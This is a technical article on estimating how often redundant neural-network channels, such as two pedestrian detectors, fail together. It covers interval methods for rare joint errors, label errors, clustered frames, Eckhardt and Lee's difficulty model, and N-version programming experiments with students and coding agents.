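All these methods agree on the example table because it has 40 joint errors. When there are very few joint errors, the delta method and the bootstrap can give badly misleading intervals. In the earlier table with 60 errors for each network and none in common, φ is −0.006. Every bootstrap sample also has no joint errors, so the interval is only about −0.007 to −0.005 and seems to show a slight negative dependence. But by the 3/N bound, the true joint failure rate could be as high as 0.03%, more than eight times the rate under independence, and φ could be about 0.04.

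The simplest normal approximation for a rate, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/N), has the same problem. Suppose the true joint failure rate is 1 in 10,000 and the test has 10,000 images. There is a 37% chance of no joint failures, in which case both this formula and the bootstrap give an interval from 0 to 0, which misses the true rate. Their coverage is therefore about 63%, and it would be the same for a rate of 1 in a million and a million images. *Fast Universal Algorithms for Robustness Analysis* (2008) states more generally that for rare events the coverage of the normal approximation can be far too low even with very large samples.

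Bowyer and colleagues simulated 80,000 small evaluations of language models and found that normal and bootstrap intervals were too narrow. With 100 questions, normal 95% intervals had 92.5% coverage. They recommend Bayesian intervals or Wilson's approximate interval (1927), and consider Clopper–Pearson intervals too wide. *On the Estimation of Confidence Intervals for Binomial Population Proportions in Astronomy* (2010) likewise finds that Clopper–Pearson coverage is often far above the stated level. In the example with one expected joint failure, coverage is about 98% for Clopper–Pearson and 92% for Wilson. Clopper–Pearson is the better choice for a safety limit because its coverage never falls below the stated level, and an interval that is too wide is safer than one that is too narrow.

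Bowyer and colleagues' warning applies to evaluations with fewer than a few hundred questions. For joint failures, the number of joint errors matters more than the number of images, so 10,000 images with one joint error are still a small sample. No single number of images is safe for every purpose. André and colleagues tested confidence intervals on 24 medical imaging tasks with 19 models each, and found that reliable intervals needed from a few dozen to several thousand cases.

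φ and kappa can also be impossible to calculate or interpret. If neither network makes an error, both are undefined. If only one network makes errors, kappa is zero however many it makes, and Klein and colleagues found that samples like this bias bootstrap estimates of kappa downwards when accuracy is high. They recommend at least 1,000 trials and an accuracy of around 75%, and no more than 90%. Nobody would make a pedestrian detector worse to follow this advice, but an engineer can match the number of errors. A thousand trials at 75% accuracy give 250 errors per classifier, and a detector with an error rate of 1% needs 25,000 images to make as many.

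### Choosing the best of many pairs

Developers often train several networks and select the pair with the fewest joint errors. Seven networks form 21 pairs, and twelve form 66. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) reports joint error probabilities for 66 pairs. The selected pair's low error count is usually due partly to chance, so its joint error rate on the test data used to select it is too optimistic.

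Suppose all 21 pairs have a true joint failure rate of 0.40%. Each pair then has 40 joint errors on average in 10,000 images, with a standard deviation of about 6. If the counts varied independently, the lowest of the 21 would typically be about 28. A developer who chose that pair would report a rate of 0.28% with a one-sided upper limit of 0.38%, which is below the true rate. In practice the pairs share networks and images, so their counts tend to rise and fall together and the bias is somewhat smaller.

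The bias matters less when the pairs' true joint error rates differ. In the simulator study by Nagao and Machida, joint error rates for 21 pairs ranged from 7.1% to 15.8%. With 2,000 independent images, the standard error at the lower end would be at most about 0.6 percentage points, so chance cannot explain the whole range. The best pair's 7.1% is still probably a little too low.

One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% error by the number of pairs. For 21 pairs, each upper limit then needs a confidence level of 99.76%. With 28 joint errors, the limit rises from 0.38% to 0.47%, and with none, it rises from 3/N to 6/N. The count has to include pairs the developer tried and abandoned, and each detection threshold tried for a pair counts as another comparison.

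The developer can instead select the pair on one set of images and test it on another. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* similarly fixes the parameters of its routing method on calibration data before the final test. If the developer splits the 10,000 images in half and the chosen pair has 20 joint errors among the second 5,000, the estimate is 0.40% and the interval is 0.24% to 0.62%. This interval is wider than the one from all 10,000 images, but it is free from selection bias.

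Comparisons across many groups are also difficult because groups that share a network are not independent. Chen examined all 455 groups of three that can be formed from 15 language models to see whether voting helps more when errors are less correlated. An ordinary bootstrap that treated the groups as independent gave an interval about three times too narrow. When the interval accounted for the shared models, the effect was no longer significant.

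Rankings can be equally uncertain. Klein and colleagues recalculated how closely the errors of 52 vision models matched those of humans, and found that every model's confidence interval overlapped those of the models ranked next to it. In a separate benchmark, any of the top ten models could have been second best. If the intervals for pairs of networks overlap in a similar way, a developer can reasonably choose between the pairs on cost or individual accuracy.

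## Label errors, repeated scenes and selective logging

The intervals in the previous section account for chance but not for faults in the data. If the labels are wrong, or if images are selected for the test based on the channels' own outputs, a larger test only narrows the interval around the wrong value.

### Wrong labels

When the label on an image is wrong and both networks are right, the scoring program records a joint error. Suppose a review finds that 20 of the 40 joint errors in the example table are of this kind. Each network then has 80 errors, 20 of them shared. The joint failure rate falls from 0.40% to 0.20%, and the conditional co-failure probability falls from 0.40 to 20/80 = 0.25.

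This bias grows as networks improve. Suppose two networks fail independently, each on 0.1% of images, and 0.2% of the labels are wrong. The test records an error rate of about 0.3% for each network and a joint error rate of about 0.2%, so the conditional probability appears to be 0.67 when its true value is 0.001.

A wrong label can also hide a joint failure if both networks make the same mistake as the labeller. Random labelling mistakes rarely do this, because the networks are both right far more often than both wrong. In a yes/no task, flipping 0.2% of the labels in the example at random would create about 20 false joint errors and hide about 0.1 real ones, although labelling mistakes are seldom random.

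Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, had annotators relabel four widely used image datasets, with at least 11 judging each object. KITTI and Cityscapes contain street scenes, while COCO and Pascal VOC contain everyday photographs. The table gives the label errors they found as a percentage of the number of original labels. The strict count includes only objects at least 40 pixels high whose class had a probability of at least 80% based on the annotators' answers. The loose count includes objects of any size with a probability of at least 50%.

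| Data set | Missing objects, loose | Missing objects, strict | Misplaced boxes, strict | Wrong class, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 8.4% | 3.6% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| COCO | 44.1% | 7.3% | 9.5% | 0.3% |
| KITTI | 57.4% | 2.4% | 5.5% | 1.2% |
| Pascal VOC | 11.6% | 2.4% | 4.1% | 0.1% |

The loose figures for KITTI and COCO partly reflect the original labelling rules, which let labellers leave some regions unlabelled or label a crowd as one group. Even the strict figures are high for a safety test, because a detector that misses 1% of pedestrians has a lower error rate than any of these sets of labels.

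The effect of a label error on a joint count depends on the type of error. If a labeled box is badly misplaced, two accurate detectors both fail to match it, and the program records a joint miss and a joint false alarm. If an object has no label, the program records a joint false alarm when both detectors find it, and does not count the real joint miss when both miss it.

### Reviewing the joint errors

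Re-adjudication corrects false joint errors by having people look again at every image that both networks apparently got wrong. It takes little time because joint errors are few. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, relabelled the pedestrians in part of KITTI. Their most careful procedure collected about 48 answers per box on whether the box contained a pedestrian, which took about 125 seconds of annotators' time in total. At that rate, 40 joint errors with one box each would take less than an hour and a half.

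In the same study, Penquitt and colleagues concluded that low-quality relabelling adds more errors than it removes. Their quickest procedure asked 11 people a single question about each box and took 38 seconds, but it introduced several hundred new errors.

Reviewers should also not see the networks' answers, which could influence their own. In the 2026 study, suggesting a class to annotators raised the average share of answers naming that class by 16.8 percentage points for kitchen objects in COCO, but there was no such effect in KITTI.

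If reviewers check only the 40 joint errors, label corrections can only lower the count. They should also check the 120 images on which only one network appeared to be wrong, because corrections there can add joint errors. This happens when B matched a wrong label and A gave a different wrong answer.

Some of the 9,840 images that both networks apparently got right may also be joint failures. Reviewing all of them would be slow, and a random sample gives only a loose bound on the number of missed failures. If a sample of 1,000 contains none, the 3/N bound still allows a rate of 0.3%, or about 30 missed joint failures among the 9,840, compared with the 40 recorded.

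### Labels that share the channels' errors

Developers often use software to produce labels because labelling by hand is slow. If the software uses the same sensors as the channels, or a larger model trained on the same images, it tends to overlook the same objects. An object that the software and all the channels miss does not appear in the labels, so the estimated joint failure rate is too low.

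Suppose a test set has 10,000 labelled pedestrians, and both detectors miss 40 of them. The labelling software failed to label another 240 pedestrians, mostly small or half hidden, and both detectors miss 60 of these. The true joint miss rate is 100/10,240, or 0.98%, but the measured rate is 0.40%. Reviewing the 40 recorded misses would not reveal the other 60.

Human labels can have the same fault, because a person looking at a camera image cannot label a pedestrian lost in glare. Networks can also learn the labellers' omissions. Penquitt and colleagues scored detectors on KITTI with the original and the new labels, using average precision, a measure from 0 to 100 that penalises both misses and false alarms. With the new labels, the score of YOLOv8-L, fine-tuned for KITTI, fell from 74.7 to 26.7. The score of Grounding DINO, a general detector that searches for objects named in text, rose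 from 29.2 to 39.4. This moved Grounding DINO from fourth of six to first on KITTI, although Penquitt and colleagues describe model rankings as largely stable across the four data sets.

They suggest that the fine-tuned detectors were biased towards their training data. Two such detectors could miss the same distant pedestrians, and if the test labels also omitted those pedestrians, both detectors would be scored as correct.

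A better reference uses information that the channels lack. Labellers can look at later frames, in which the car is closer and the pedestrian is easier to see, or at data from a sensor that neither channel uses. On a test track, engineers know where they placed each dummy. *Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen* (Berk, Schubert and colleagues, 2018) notes that road tests need high-performance reference sensors and sometimes manual labelling, which is hard to sustain over the distances required.

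### Estimating error rates without a reference

Berk and colleagues, from the Technical University of Munich and Audi, therefore developed a method that compares redundant sensors with one another and needs no labels, so it could use recordings from ordinary cars. At each moment, an object is either present or absent in a chosen area near the car, and each sensor either reports an object or does not. The method treats the true state as unknown. It estimates how often an object is present, how often each sensor detects an object that is there, and how often each sensor reports one that is not. The estimates are the values that best explain how often each combination of sensor reports occurs.

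This requires an assumption about dependence. Three sensors can produce 2³ = 8 combinations of reports, and the frequencies add up to 1, so the data supply seven independent numbers. If the sensors err independently, the unknowns are the probability that an object is present and two error rates for each sensor, which also makes seven. Estimating them uses all the data, leaving nothing to measure dependence. Two sensors supply only three numbers for five unknowns, so for a single pair the method needs further information even if the errors are independent.

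Wrongly assuming that errors are independent can hide almost every joint failure. Suppose 1,000 pedestrians pass three sensors that never give false alarms. Fifty are invisible to all three sensors, and each sensor independently misses 5% of the other 950. A model that assumes independent errors fits the reports perfectly, but it estimates that only 950 pedestrians passed. It also estimates each sensor's miss rate at 5% instead of 9.75%, and the number of pedestrians missed by all three sensors at about 0.1 instead of 50. More data would not help, because a pedestrian whom every sensor misses produces the same reports as an empty road.

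Berk's group therefore models dependence, but an analyst still has to choose its form. *Reliability Assessment of Safety-Critical Sensor Information* (Berk, Schubert and colleagues, 2019) reports that the method recovered the correct reliabilities from synthetic data when the dependence model was adequate. It describes checking that model without a reference as the main challenge.

Results with real sensors are mixed. Kryda, Berk and colleagues (2021), in *Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities Without Ground Truth*, compared the method's estimates with labelled data from five sensors and found them to be of the right order of magnitude. Kryda, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth*, applied the method to recordings from the self-driving company Waymo. Some estimates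 were close, but they were not robust to changes in the method's parameters. Such estimates are too imprecise for a joint failure rate on which a safety claim depends.

Engineers can instead assume several values for the dependence between errors and report how much the estimate changes. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Silence Is Not Assurance*, did this for lane keeping assist, which shows drivers whether it detects the lane markings. In 13 vehicle models, they compared this display with a separate camera system's confidence and with the driver's steering. Assuming independent errors, they estimated that the display reported a loss of detection in 47% of the seconds when the markings were hard to perceive.

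Three signals were too few to estimate the error correlation, so Yang and colleagues set the correlation between the display and the camera system to 25%, 50% and 100% of its maximum. The estimate became 42%, 39% and 45%, respectively. For the one Honda model, it fell from 79% to as low as 58%. The assumption of independence had made the display look better because shared errors counted as evidence that both signals were right.

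### Logs triggered by disagreement

A fleet records far more data than its developer can store or label, so the developer has to choose which moments to save. The developer can use disagreement between channels as a trigger, since it shows without any labels that at least one channel is wrong. This trigger doesn't save moments when the channels make the same error, such as when both detectors miss a pedestrian.

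If the example table records missed pedestrians, a log of disagreements contains the 120 single misses and none of the 40 joint misses, so beta estimated from this log would be zero. If the networks instead classify signs and choose the same wrong label on 25 of their 40 joint errors, as in the earlier example, the log includes only the other 15 joint errors. The conditional co-failure probability estimated from the log is then 15/75 = 0.20 instead of 0.40.

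The KITTI pedestrian study documents the same selection in label checking rather than in a fleet. Penquitt and colleagues tested a procedure in which people review only the boxes that a detector reports but the original labels lack. This procedure cannot find pedestrians that both the detector and the labels miss. Of 330 missing or misplaced labels, reviewers could find 186 with one detector and 260 with another. When the count included smaller pedestrians, the procedure missed up to 66% of the label errors.

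Other triggers can bias the result upwards, because a log of collisions and emergency stops contains an unusually high share of joint failures. The lane-keeping recordings also came from a collection of difficult driving. The markings really were hard to perceive for 30% of the display's "not detected" reports in these recordings, and Yang and colleagues expect a lower share in routine driving.

One remedy is to save a random sample of the moments when the channels agree, and to weight it by the inverse of the sampling rate. Suppose a fleet meets a million pedestrians and the rates in the example table apply. The detectors disagree on 12,000 of them. If the cars save all of these and 1 in 100 of the other 988,000, the random sample contains 9,880 encounters, including about 40 joint misses. Each joint miss counts as 100, which gives the correct total of about 4,000, with a standard error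 of about 630.

Finding those 40 misses still requires a reference that does not share the detectors' errors. The driver's reaction could serve as one, but it may be weak. In the lane-keeping study, strong steering followed only 29% of the seconds when the markings were hard to perceive, and much of that steering was for bends in the road.

### Frames from the same scene

Repeated scenes make an estimate look more precise than it is. If a van hides a pedestrian from both detectors for two seconds, a camera running at 25 frames per second records 50 joint misses, but they are not 50 independent pieces of evidence. Test plans often ignore this. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how the driving-safety standard ISO 21448 uses a Poisson distribution to calculate a test distance for automatic emergency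 braking. This distribution assumes that the hazardous events are independent.

Suppose the test consists of clusters of m frames, and the joint-failure indicators of any two frames in a cluster have correlation r. If each indicator has variance σ², the variance of a cluster's total is

mσ² + m(m − 1)rσ² = mσ²[1 + (m − 1)r]

Independent frames would give mσ². The ratio, 1 + (m − 1)r, is the design effect. Dividing the number of frames by it gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent frames that would be equally informative. For 10,000 frames in 200 clusters of 50, the results are as follows:

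| Within-cluster correlation r | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 1.49 | 6,711 |
| 0.1 | 5.9 | 1,695 |
| 0.5 | 25.5 | 392 |
| 1 | 50 | 200 |

With r = 0.1, the 10,000 frames carry as much information as about 1,700 independent ones. The estimated joint failure rate is still 0.40%, but its 95% interval widens from 0.29%–0.54% to roughly 0.16%–0.83%. If the test finds no joint failures, the upper bound is about 0.18% instead of 0.03%. In that case r cannot be estimated for joint failures, so it is safer to treat each cluster as a single trial. With 200 clusters, the upper bound on the probability that a cluster contains a joint failure is then 3/200, or 1.5%.

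A simple way to reduce the correlation is to discard most of the frames. Gottschalk and colleagues assume one usable frame for every 1 to 10 metres driven, which they call an ad hoc choice. Spacing frames by distance also prevents slow traffic from dominating the count. But dirt on a lens or an unusual coat can cause errors for much longer than 10 metres, and thinning the data also discards scarce failures. When Yang and colleagues kept only every fifth second, their overall estimate rose only from 47% to 49%, but the Honda estimate rose from 79% to 95% because so few relevant seconds remained.

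The cluster bootstrap keeps every frame and requires no value for r. It works like the ordinary bootstrap but draws whole drives or scenes instead of single images.

Yang and colleagues resampled by route because their 39,800 seconds of driving came from only 89 routes. Their interval for the 47% estimate runs from 34% to 62%. Treating seconds as independent can make an interval misleadingly narrow. For example, the display showed a loss of detection in 1,818 (45%) of the 4,054 seconds when the camera system had low confidence. If those seconds were independent, the interval for the 45% would be only 43% to 46%. Part of the difference in width comes from extra uncertainty in the model behind the 47%, but repeated seconds from the same routes probably account for much of it.

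Suppose all 40 joint errors in the example come from one of the 200 scenes. With resampling by scene, some bootstrap samples omit that scene and others include it two or three times, so the interval runs from 0% to 1.2%. Even this interval is unreliable, because the 40 errors are effectively a single event.

The clusters must be large enough to contain whatever causes the shared errors. If the 200 scenes come from five drives, and rain on one drive causes most of the failures, resampling by scene still gives too narrow an interval. Resampling by drive would be right in principle, but five drives are too few for a reliable bootstrap, and the only solution is to record more. Developers should also put all frames from a drive in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise both networks will have trained on near-copies of the test images, and the estimate of their joint failure rate will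 be too low.

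## Estimating co-failure by difficulty and by slice

Two channels developed independently can still fail together because some inputs are hard for both. Software engineers found this in the 1980s when they tested separately written programs. Their explanation suggests analysing neural networks by dividing the test inputs into slices of similar difficulty and studying the joint failures in each.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

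In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program from the same specification without discussing it with each other. The program reads simulated radar reflections and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million random inputs, compared its 241 outputs per input with those of a reference program, and counted any difference as a failure.

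Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was about 0.07%. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, about 127 inputs would have caused two or more to fail, so the observed count was about 100 standard deviations higher than expected.

In the published counts, an average pair of programs failed together on 13 inputs in a million, compared with the 0.4 expected if they failed independently. An average program failed on about 700 in a million, so adding a second would still have reduced failures by a factor of about 54. Bloomfield and colleagues, citing this experiment and a large programming competition, put the average gain from a second program at one to two orders of magnitude.

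Pairs of programs differed greatly in how often they failed together. Program 8, from the University of Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and program 20, from the University of California, failed on all 323 of those inputs, so adding program 20 to program 8 would have achieved nothing. Programs 6 and 22 failed on 1,149 and 9,656 inputs but failed together on only 15, close to the 11 expected by chance.

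Some of the shared failures came from the same misunderstanding of geometry. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one student tested for an angle of zero and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a line. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program also failed on all 37 inputs where the mistake made the second fail. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the problem were hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

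The experiment covered one problem and programs of at most about 1,000 lines, and Knight and Leveson say they do not know whether the result extends to other programs.

### Joint failure and the variance of difficulty

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain such results with a model of difficulty. The difficulty of an input x, written θ(x), is the share of programs that fail on x, out of all those that developers might write to one specification. For neural networks, the population could be all the networks that one training recipe would produce from different random starting weights.

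Suppose an engineer picks two channels from this population at random, independently of each other. The joint failure probability follows in three steps:

1. On a given input x, each channel fails with probability θ(x), so both fail with probability θ(x)².
2. Averaged over the operational profile, the failure probability of one channel is p = E[θ] and the joint failure probability is p_AB = E[θ²].
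3. The variance of θ is E[θ²] − (E[θ])², so

p_AB = p² + Var(θ)

The first term is the joint failure probability under independence. The second term is zero only if every input is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee consider unlikely in most applications. They also point out that a low failure rate does not imply independence, because independence depends on how much the difficulty varies.

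Suppose that 90% of inputs have a failure rate of 0.001 and the other 10% have a failure rate of 0.091. The channels fail independently within each group:

| Group | Share of inputs | Failure rate of one channel | Joint failure rate | Contribution to p_AB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.0000009 |
| Hard | 10% | 0.091 | 0.008281 | 0.0008281 |
| All | 100% | 0.010 | 0.000829 | |

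The joint failure probability is about 0.00083, eight times the 0.0001 expected from the average failure rate. About 99.9% of joint failures occur on hard inputs, where each additional channel fails 9.1% of the time. A second channel therefore reduces failures by a factor of only 12, and a third by a further factor of 11.

The model also gives a meaning to the error correlation. For two channels with equal p,

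φ = Var(θ) / [p(1 − p)]

The denominator is the largest variance that difficulty can have for a given p. φ reaches 1 when, on each input, either every channel fails or none does. In the example above, φ is only 0.07. The example table has a φ of 0.39, so for difficulty alone to cause its 40 joint errors, each network's errors would have to be much more concentrated. For instance, they could all fall on the same 250 of the 10,000 images, with each network failing on 40% of those.

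If more than half the population fails on an input, adding channels to a majority vote makes a wrong majority more likely. Eckhardt and Lee also calculated an example in which programs fail on average twice in 10,000 inputs and no input causes more than 10% of them to fail. Getting the failure probability of a majority vote below one in a billion would take 17 programs, compared with five if the programs failed independently. They made up the difficulty distribution in this example because almost no data existed.

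### Channels built in different ways

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 to channels from two different populations, such as programs written by two different methods. An input now has two difficulties, θ_A(x) and θ_B(x), and the same steps give

p_AB = p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. Channels from different populations can therefore fail together less often than independent channels would, if the inputs that are hard for one are easy for the other.

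For example, suppose a camera channel fails on 9.1% of demands in darkness and 0.1% of all others, while a radar channel fails on 9.1% of demands near metal barriers and 0.1% of all others. Darkness and barriers each account for 10% of demands and never occur together. Each channel still has an average failure rate of 1%, but the joint failure probability is 0.000019, about a fifth of the 0.0001 expected under independence. Two camera channels would have a joint failure probability of 0.00083, as before. In practice, darkness and barriers do sometimes occur together, and those demands are hard for both channels.

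The formula also gives a reason to mix methods when neither is clearly better. Since θ_A θ_B is never more than the average of θ_A² and θ_B², a mixed pair's average probability of failing together is at most the mean of the probabilities for an all-A pair and an all-B pair. The mixed pair may still be worse than the better of those two pairs.

### The experiment repeated with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with the original specification, using coding agents (language models that can write, run and correct code). They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed 200 random tests.

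On a million new inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more failed on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected under independence. One unreliable program failed on 10,469 inputs and accounts for about 85 of the 115 expected coincidences, so the overall ratio understates the correlation among the other programs' failures. Among the 13 Pascal programs, two or more failed on 419 inputs, compared with 2.7 expected.

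Most of the overlap came from one error in two of the 15 launch conditions, which depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. Of the 210 pairs of programs in which both failed at least once, 121 failed on exactly the same inputs, and many of these pairs used different languages or agents. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, difficulty is high on the few inputs where the choice of circle matters and close to zero on almost all the others.

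Writing programs in different languages or with different agents does not prevent coincident failures if the programs share a misunderstanding. Rovai (2026), in *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent*, asked language models to write independent checks of a satellite count that relied on misread status codes, and 72 of the 75 checks gave the same wrong count.

Voting still helped in the repeated experiment. The mean number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups of three had no failures at all. Ron and colleagues call this clear evidence for N-version programming. However, 10,296 of those groups contained at least two programs that never failed, so the vote was always right whatever the third program did. The high share of groups without failures is therefore due more to the number of perfect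 programs than to their diversity.

### A procedure for slices

Bloomfield and colleagues recommend using measured failure correlations where possible, and considering a division of the operating conditions by difficulty. For a pair of neural networks, this can be done in four steps:

1. Define the slices before looking at the test results, using properties such as light, distance and how much of a pedestrian is hidden. The slices must not overlap, and together they must cover every demand.
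2. In each slice s, count how often A fails, B fails and both fail, to estimate p_A,s, p_B,s and p_AB,s.
3. Compare the joint failures in each slice with the number expected if the networks failed independently within it.
4. Weight each slice by w_s, its share of demands in the operational profile, and add up the results: p_AB = Σ w_s p_AB,s.

The earlier example of two pedestrian detectors by day and at night shows why the third step matters:

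| Slice | Images | Missed by A | Missed by B | Joint misses expected within slice | Joint misses observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 9,000 | 45 | 45 | 0.225 | 5 |
| Night | 1,000 | 55 | 55 | 3.025 | 35 |
| Total | 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 3.25 | 40 |

Without slices, the expected number of joint misses is 1, so the observed number is 39 too high. The difference between day and night explains only 2.25 of those 39. The other 36.75 come from dependence that remains within the slices. In general,

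p_AB − p_A p_B = Cov(p_A,s, p_B,s) + Σ w_s (p_AB,s − p_A,s p_B,s)

The first term on the right is the part that differences between slices explain, and the second is the part they leave unexplained.

Better slices would explain more of the dependence. Suppose all the misses occur among 250 images in which the pedestrian is mostly hidden, and each detector misses 100 of those. If the detectors fail independently within this slice, the expected number of joint misses is 100 × 100/250 = 40, which is the number observed. Hidden pedestrians would then account for all the dependence. Real slices are unlikely to explain all of it, because two pedestrians in the same slice can still differ in clothing, posture and background.

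The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel significance test combines the evidence from all the slices, which is useful when each has only a few joint failures. It subtracts the total expected number of joint failures from the total observed number and divides by the standard deviation. The variance in each slice is the V from the co-failure score of Nogueira and colleagues. For the day and night slices, the result is (40 − 3.25)/1.71 = 21.5 standard deviations, so the detectors are clearly dependent within the slices. Each slice is still worth checking separately, because positive dependence in one can cancel negative dependence in another.

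When a slice has no joint failures, assuming independence within it gives a low estimate of the joint failure rate. Suppose each detector misses 5 of the 500 pedestrians in a slice and they never miss the same one. Multiplying the two failure rates gives a joint failure rate of 0.01%, while the 3/N bound gives 0.6%. The lower figure depends entirely on independence, which the slice is too small to test. In the daytime slice above, assuming independence would underestimate joint misses by a factor of 22. An analyst who doesn't want to assume independence can calculate a worst-case bound for each slice instead.

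### Weighting slices by the operational profile

The fourth step corrects a test set that has the wrong mix of conditions. For the fleet in the earlier example, with 30% of its encounters at night, the calculation is

0.7 × 5/9,000 + 0.3 × 35/1,000 = 1.09%

This calculation uses the joint failures directly, so it is valid whether or not the detectors are independent within slices. Engineers should weight p_A, p_B and p_AB first and then calculate beta, because averaging beta across slices gives the wrong result. The conditional co-failure probability is 0.11 by day and 0.64 at night. Weighting these by the original 90% and 10% gives 0.16, but the correct value for the whole test is 0.40.

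For independent images, the variance of the weighted estimate is

Σ w_s² p_AB,s (1 − p_AB,s)/N_s

where N_s is the number of test images in slice s. For the fleet above, the standard error is 0.18 percentage points, and almost all of it comes from the 1,000 images taken at night. A test with 7,700 images at night and 2,300 by day would reduce it to about 0.07 points without increasing the total. The best allocation gives each slice a number of images proportional to w_s√(p_AB,s(1 − p_AB,s)), so rough estimates from a small pilot test are enough to plan a larger one.

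The weights are also estimates, drawn from field records that may be incomplete. Weighting assumes that conditions within a slice are the same in the test and in use. If all the night images in the test show lit city streets, increasing their weight does not make them represent unlit country roads. No weight can correct for a slice that is absent from the test data.

### An average population and two particular networks

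In the theory, an input's difficulty is an average over all the channels that developers might have built, but a test covers two particular networks, each of which is either right or wrong on a given image. Eckhardt and Lee stress that even if every input is equally difficult for the population, two particular programs can by chance fail on completely different inputs. Their formula predicts the average over many pairs, and the 1986 programs show how far a single pair can be from that average.

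To estimate difficulty itself, a developer has to train many networks. If 6 of 20 networks fail on an image, its estimated difficulty is 0.3. The variance of these estimates is larger than the true variance of difficulty, because 20 networks give only a rough estimate for each image. The average joint failure rate over all 190 pairs avoids this problem, since it estimates E[θ²] directly. This experiment can show whether a training recipe tends to produce networks that fail on the same images, but the developer still has to test the pair that goes into the car.

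That test also goes out of date when either network changes. Bloomfield and colleagues retrained a neural network that detects attacks on computer networks. Its accuracy rose from 97.7% to 99%, but it misclassified 784 of the 170,603 test items that it had previously classified correctly. If a second channel also failed on some of those 784, retraining would have created new joint failures. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a similar trade-off in ordinary software, where debugging makes individual programs more reliable but may also make them less diverse.

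### Confidence as a measure of difficulty

Gottschalk and colleagues ran an early, small test of whether difficulty explains the dependence between neural networks. They divided the test images into eight equal groups by the networks' uncertainty, which they used as a proxy for difficulty.

In these groups, φ never fell below 0.23, even in the least confident one, and chi-squared tests still rejected independence. If the groups had captured all the differences in difficulty, φ would have been close to zero in each.

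Gottschalk and colleagues also trained networks with a penalty for assigning probability to each other's wrong answers. In the least confident group, this reduced φ from 0.44 to 0.07 for letters and from 0.33 to 0.21 for photographs, but they considered even 0.07 too high to assume independence. A much stronger penalty reduced the overall correlation for letters to below 0.3, while average accuracy fell from 91% to about 72%.

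In the most confident groups φ was about 1.0, perhaps because of the few errors or wrong labels mentioned earlier. A φ of 1.0 means that both networks were marked wrong on exactly the same images. Having few errors makes φ imprecise, but chance alone would not bring it close to 1. Each group of letters has about 8,200 images, so if each network made three errors on random images, the errors would almost never coincide and φ would be about zero.

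Wrong labels could cause this, and so could correctly labelled letters that clearly resemble a different letter. Gottschalk and colleagues do not report the number of errors in each group, so someone would have to look at the images to tell which explanation is right.

Most joint failures can occur in the less confident groups even when φ is higher in the confident ones. Suppose each network fails on 0.1% of the most confident images, with a φ of 1.0, and on 45% of the least confident, with a φ of 0.45. Both networks then fail together on 0.1% of the most confident images and 31% of the least confident.

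Difficulty scores taken from the channels themselves can also distort the dependence. Suppose two independent networks are each unsure about 10% of images, and are wrong on half of those and right on all the others. Grouping the images by how many networks are unsure gives the following:

| Networks unsure | Share of images | Failure rate of each | Joint failure rate | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 81% | 0% | 0% | undefined |
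| One | 18% | 25% | 0% | −0.33 |
| Both | 1% | 50% | 25% | 0 |

The networks appear to have opposite weaknesses in the middle group only because of how the groups were formed. In a group where one network is unsure, the other is always right, so the group cannot contain a joint failure.

For a safety test, the more serious problem is an error that neither channel detects. If both detectors confidently report an empty road when a pedestrian is there, the image is classed as easy. Slices based on weather records, map data or human labels do not have this weakness. However, engineers can measure how often each confidence level occurs in use without labelling anything, so confidence can be a useful addition to those slices.

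### Slices with few images

Slices become sparse quickly. Four levels of light, four of weather, four of distance and four of occlusion make 256 slices, which leaves an average of 39 images per slice in a test set of 10,000. Most slices would have no joint failures. Merging slices solves this but mixes easy and hard inputs again.

Partial pooling is a compromise in which each slice's estimate moves towards the overall rate, and moves further if the slice has fewer images. A simple version adds m imaginary images with the overall joint failure rate p̄ to each slice:

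estimate = (k_s + m p̄)/(N_s + m)

Here k_s is the number of joint failures among the N_s real images. With p̄ = 0.4% and m = 500, three slices would give these results:

| Images in slice | Joint failures | Rate without pooling | Rate with pooling | One-sided 95% upper limit without pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0% | 0.33% | 3.0% |
| 100 | 2 | 2.0% | 0.67% | 6.2% |
| 5,000 | 10 | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.34% |

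A hierarchical Bayesian model estimates m from the data. The more the rates differ across well-sampled slices, the smaller m is, and the closer each slice's estimate stays to its observed rate.

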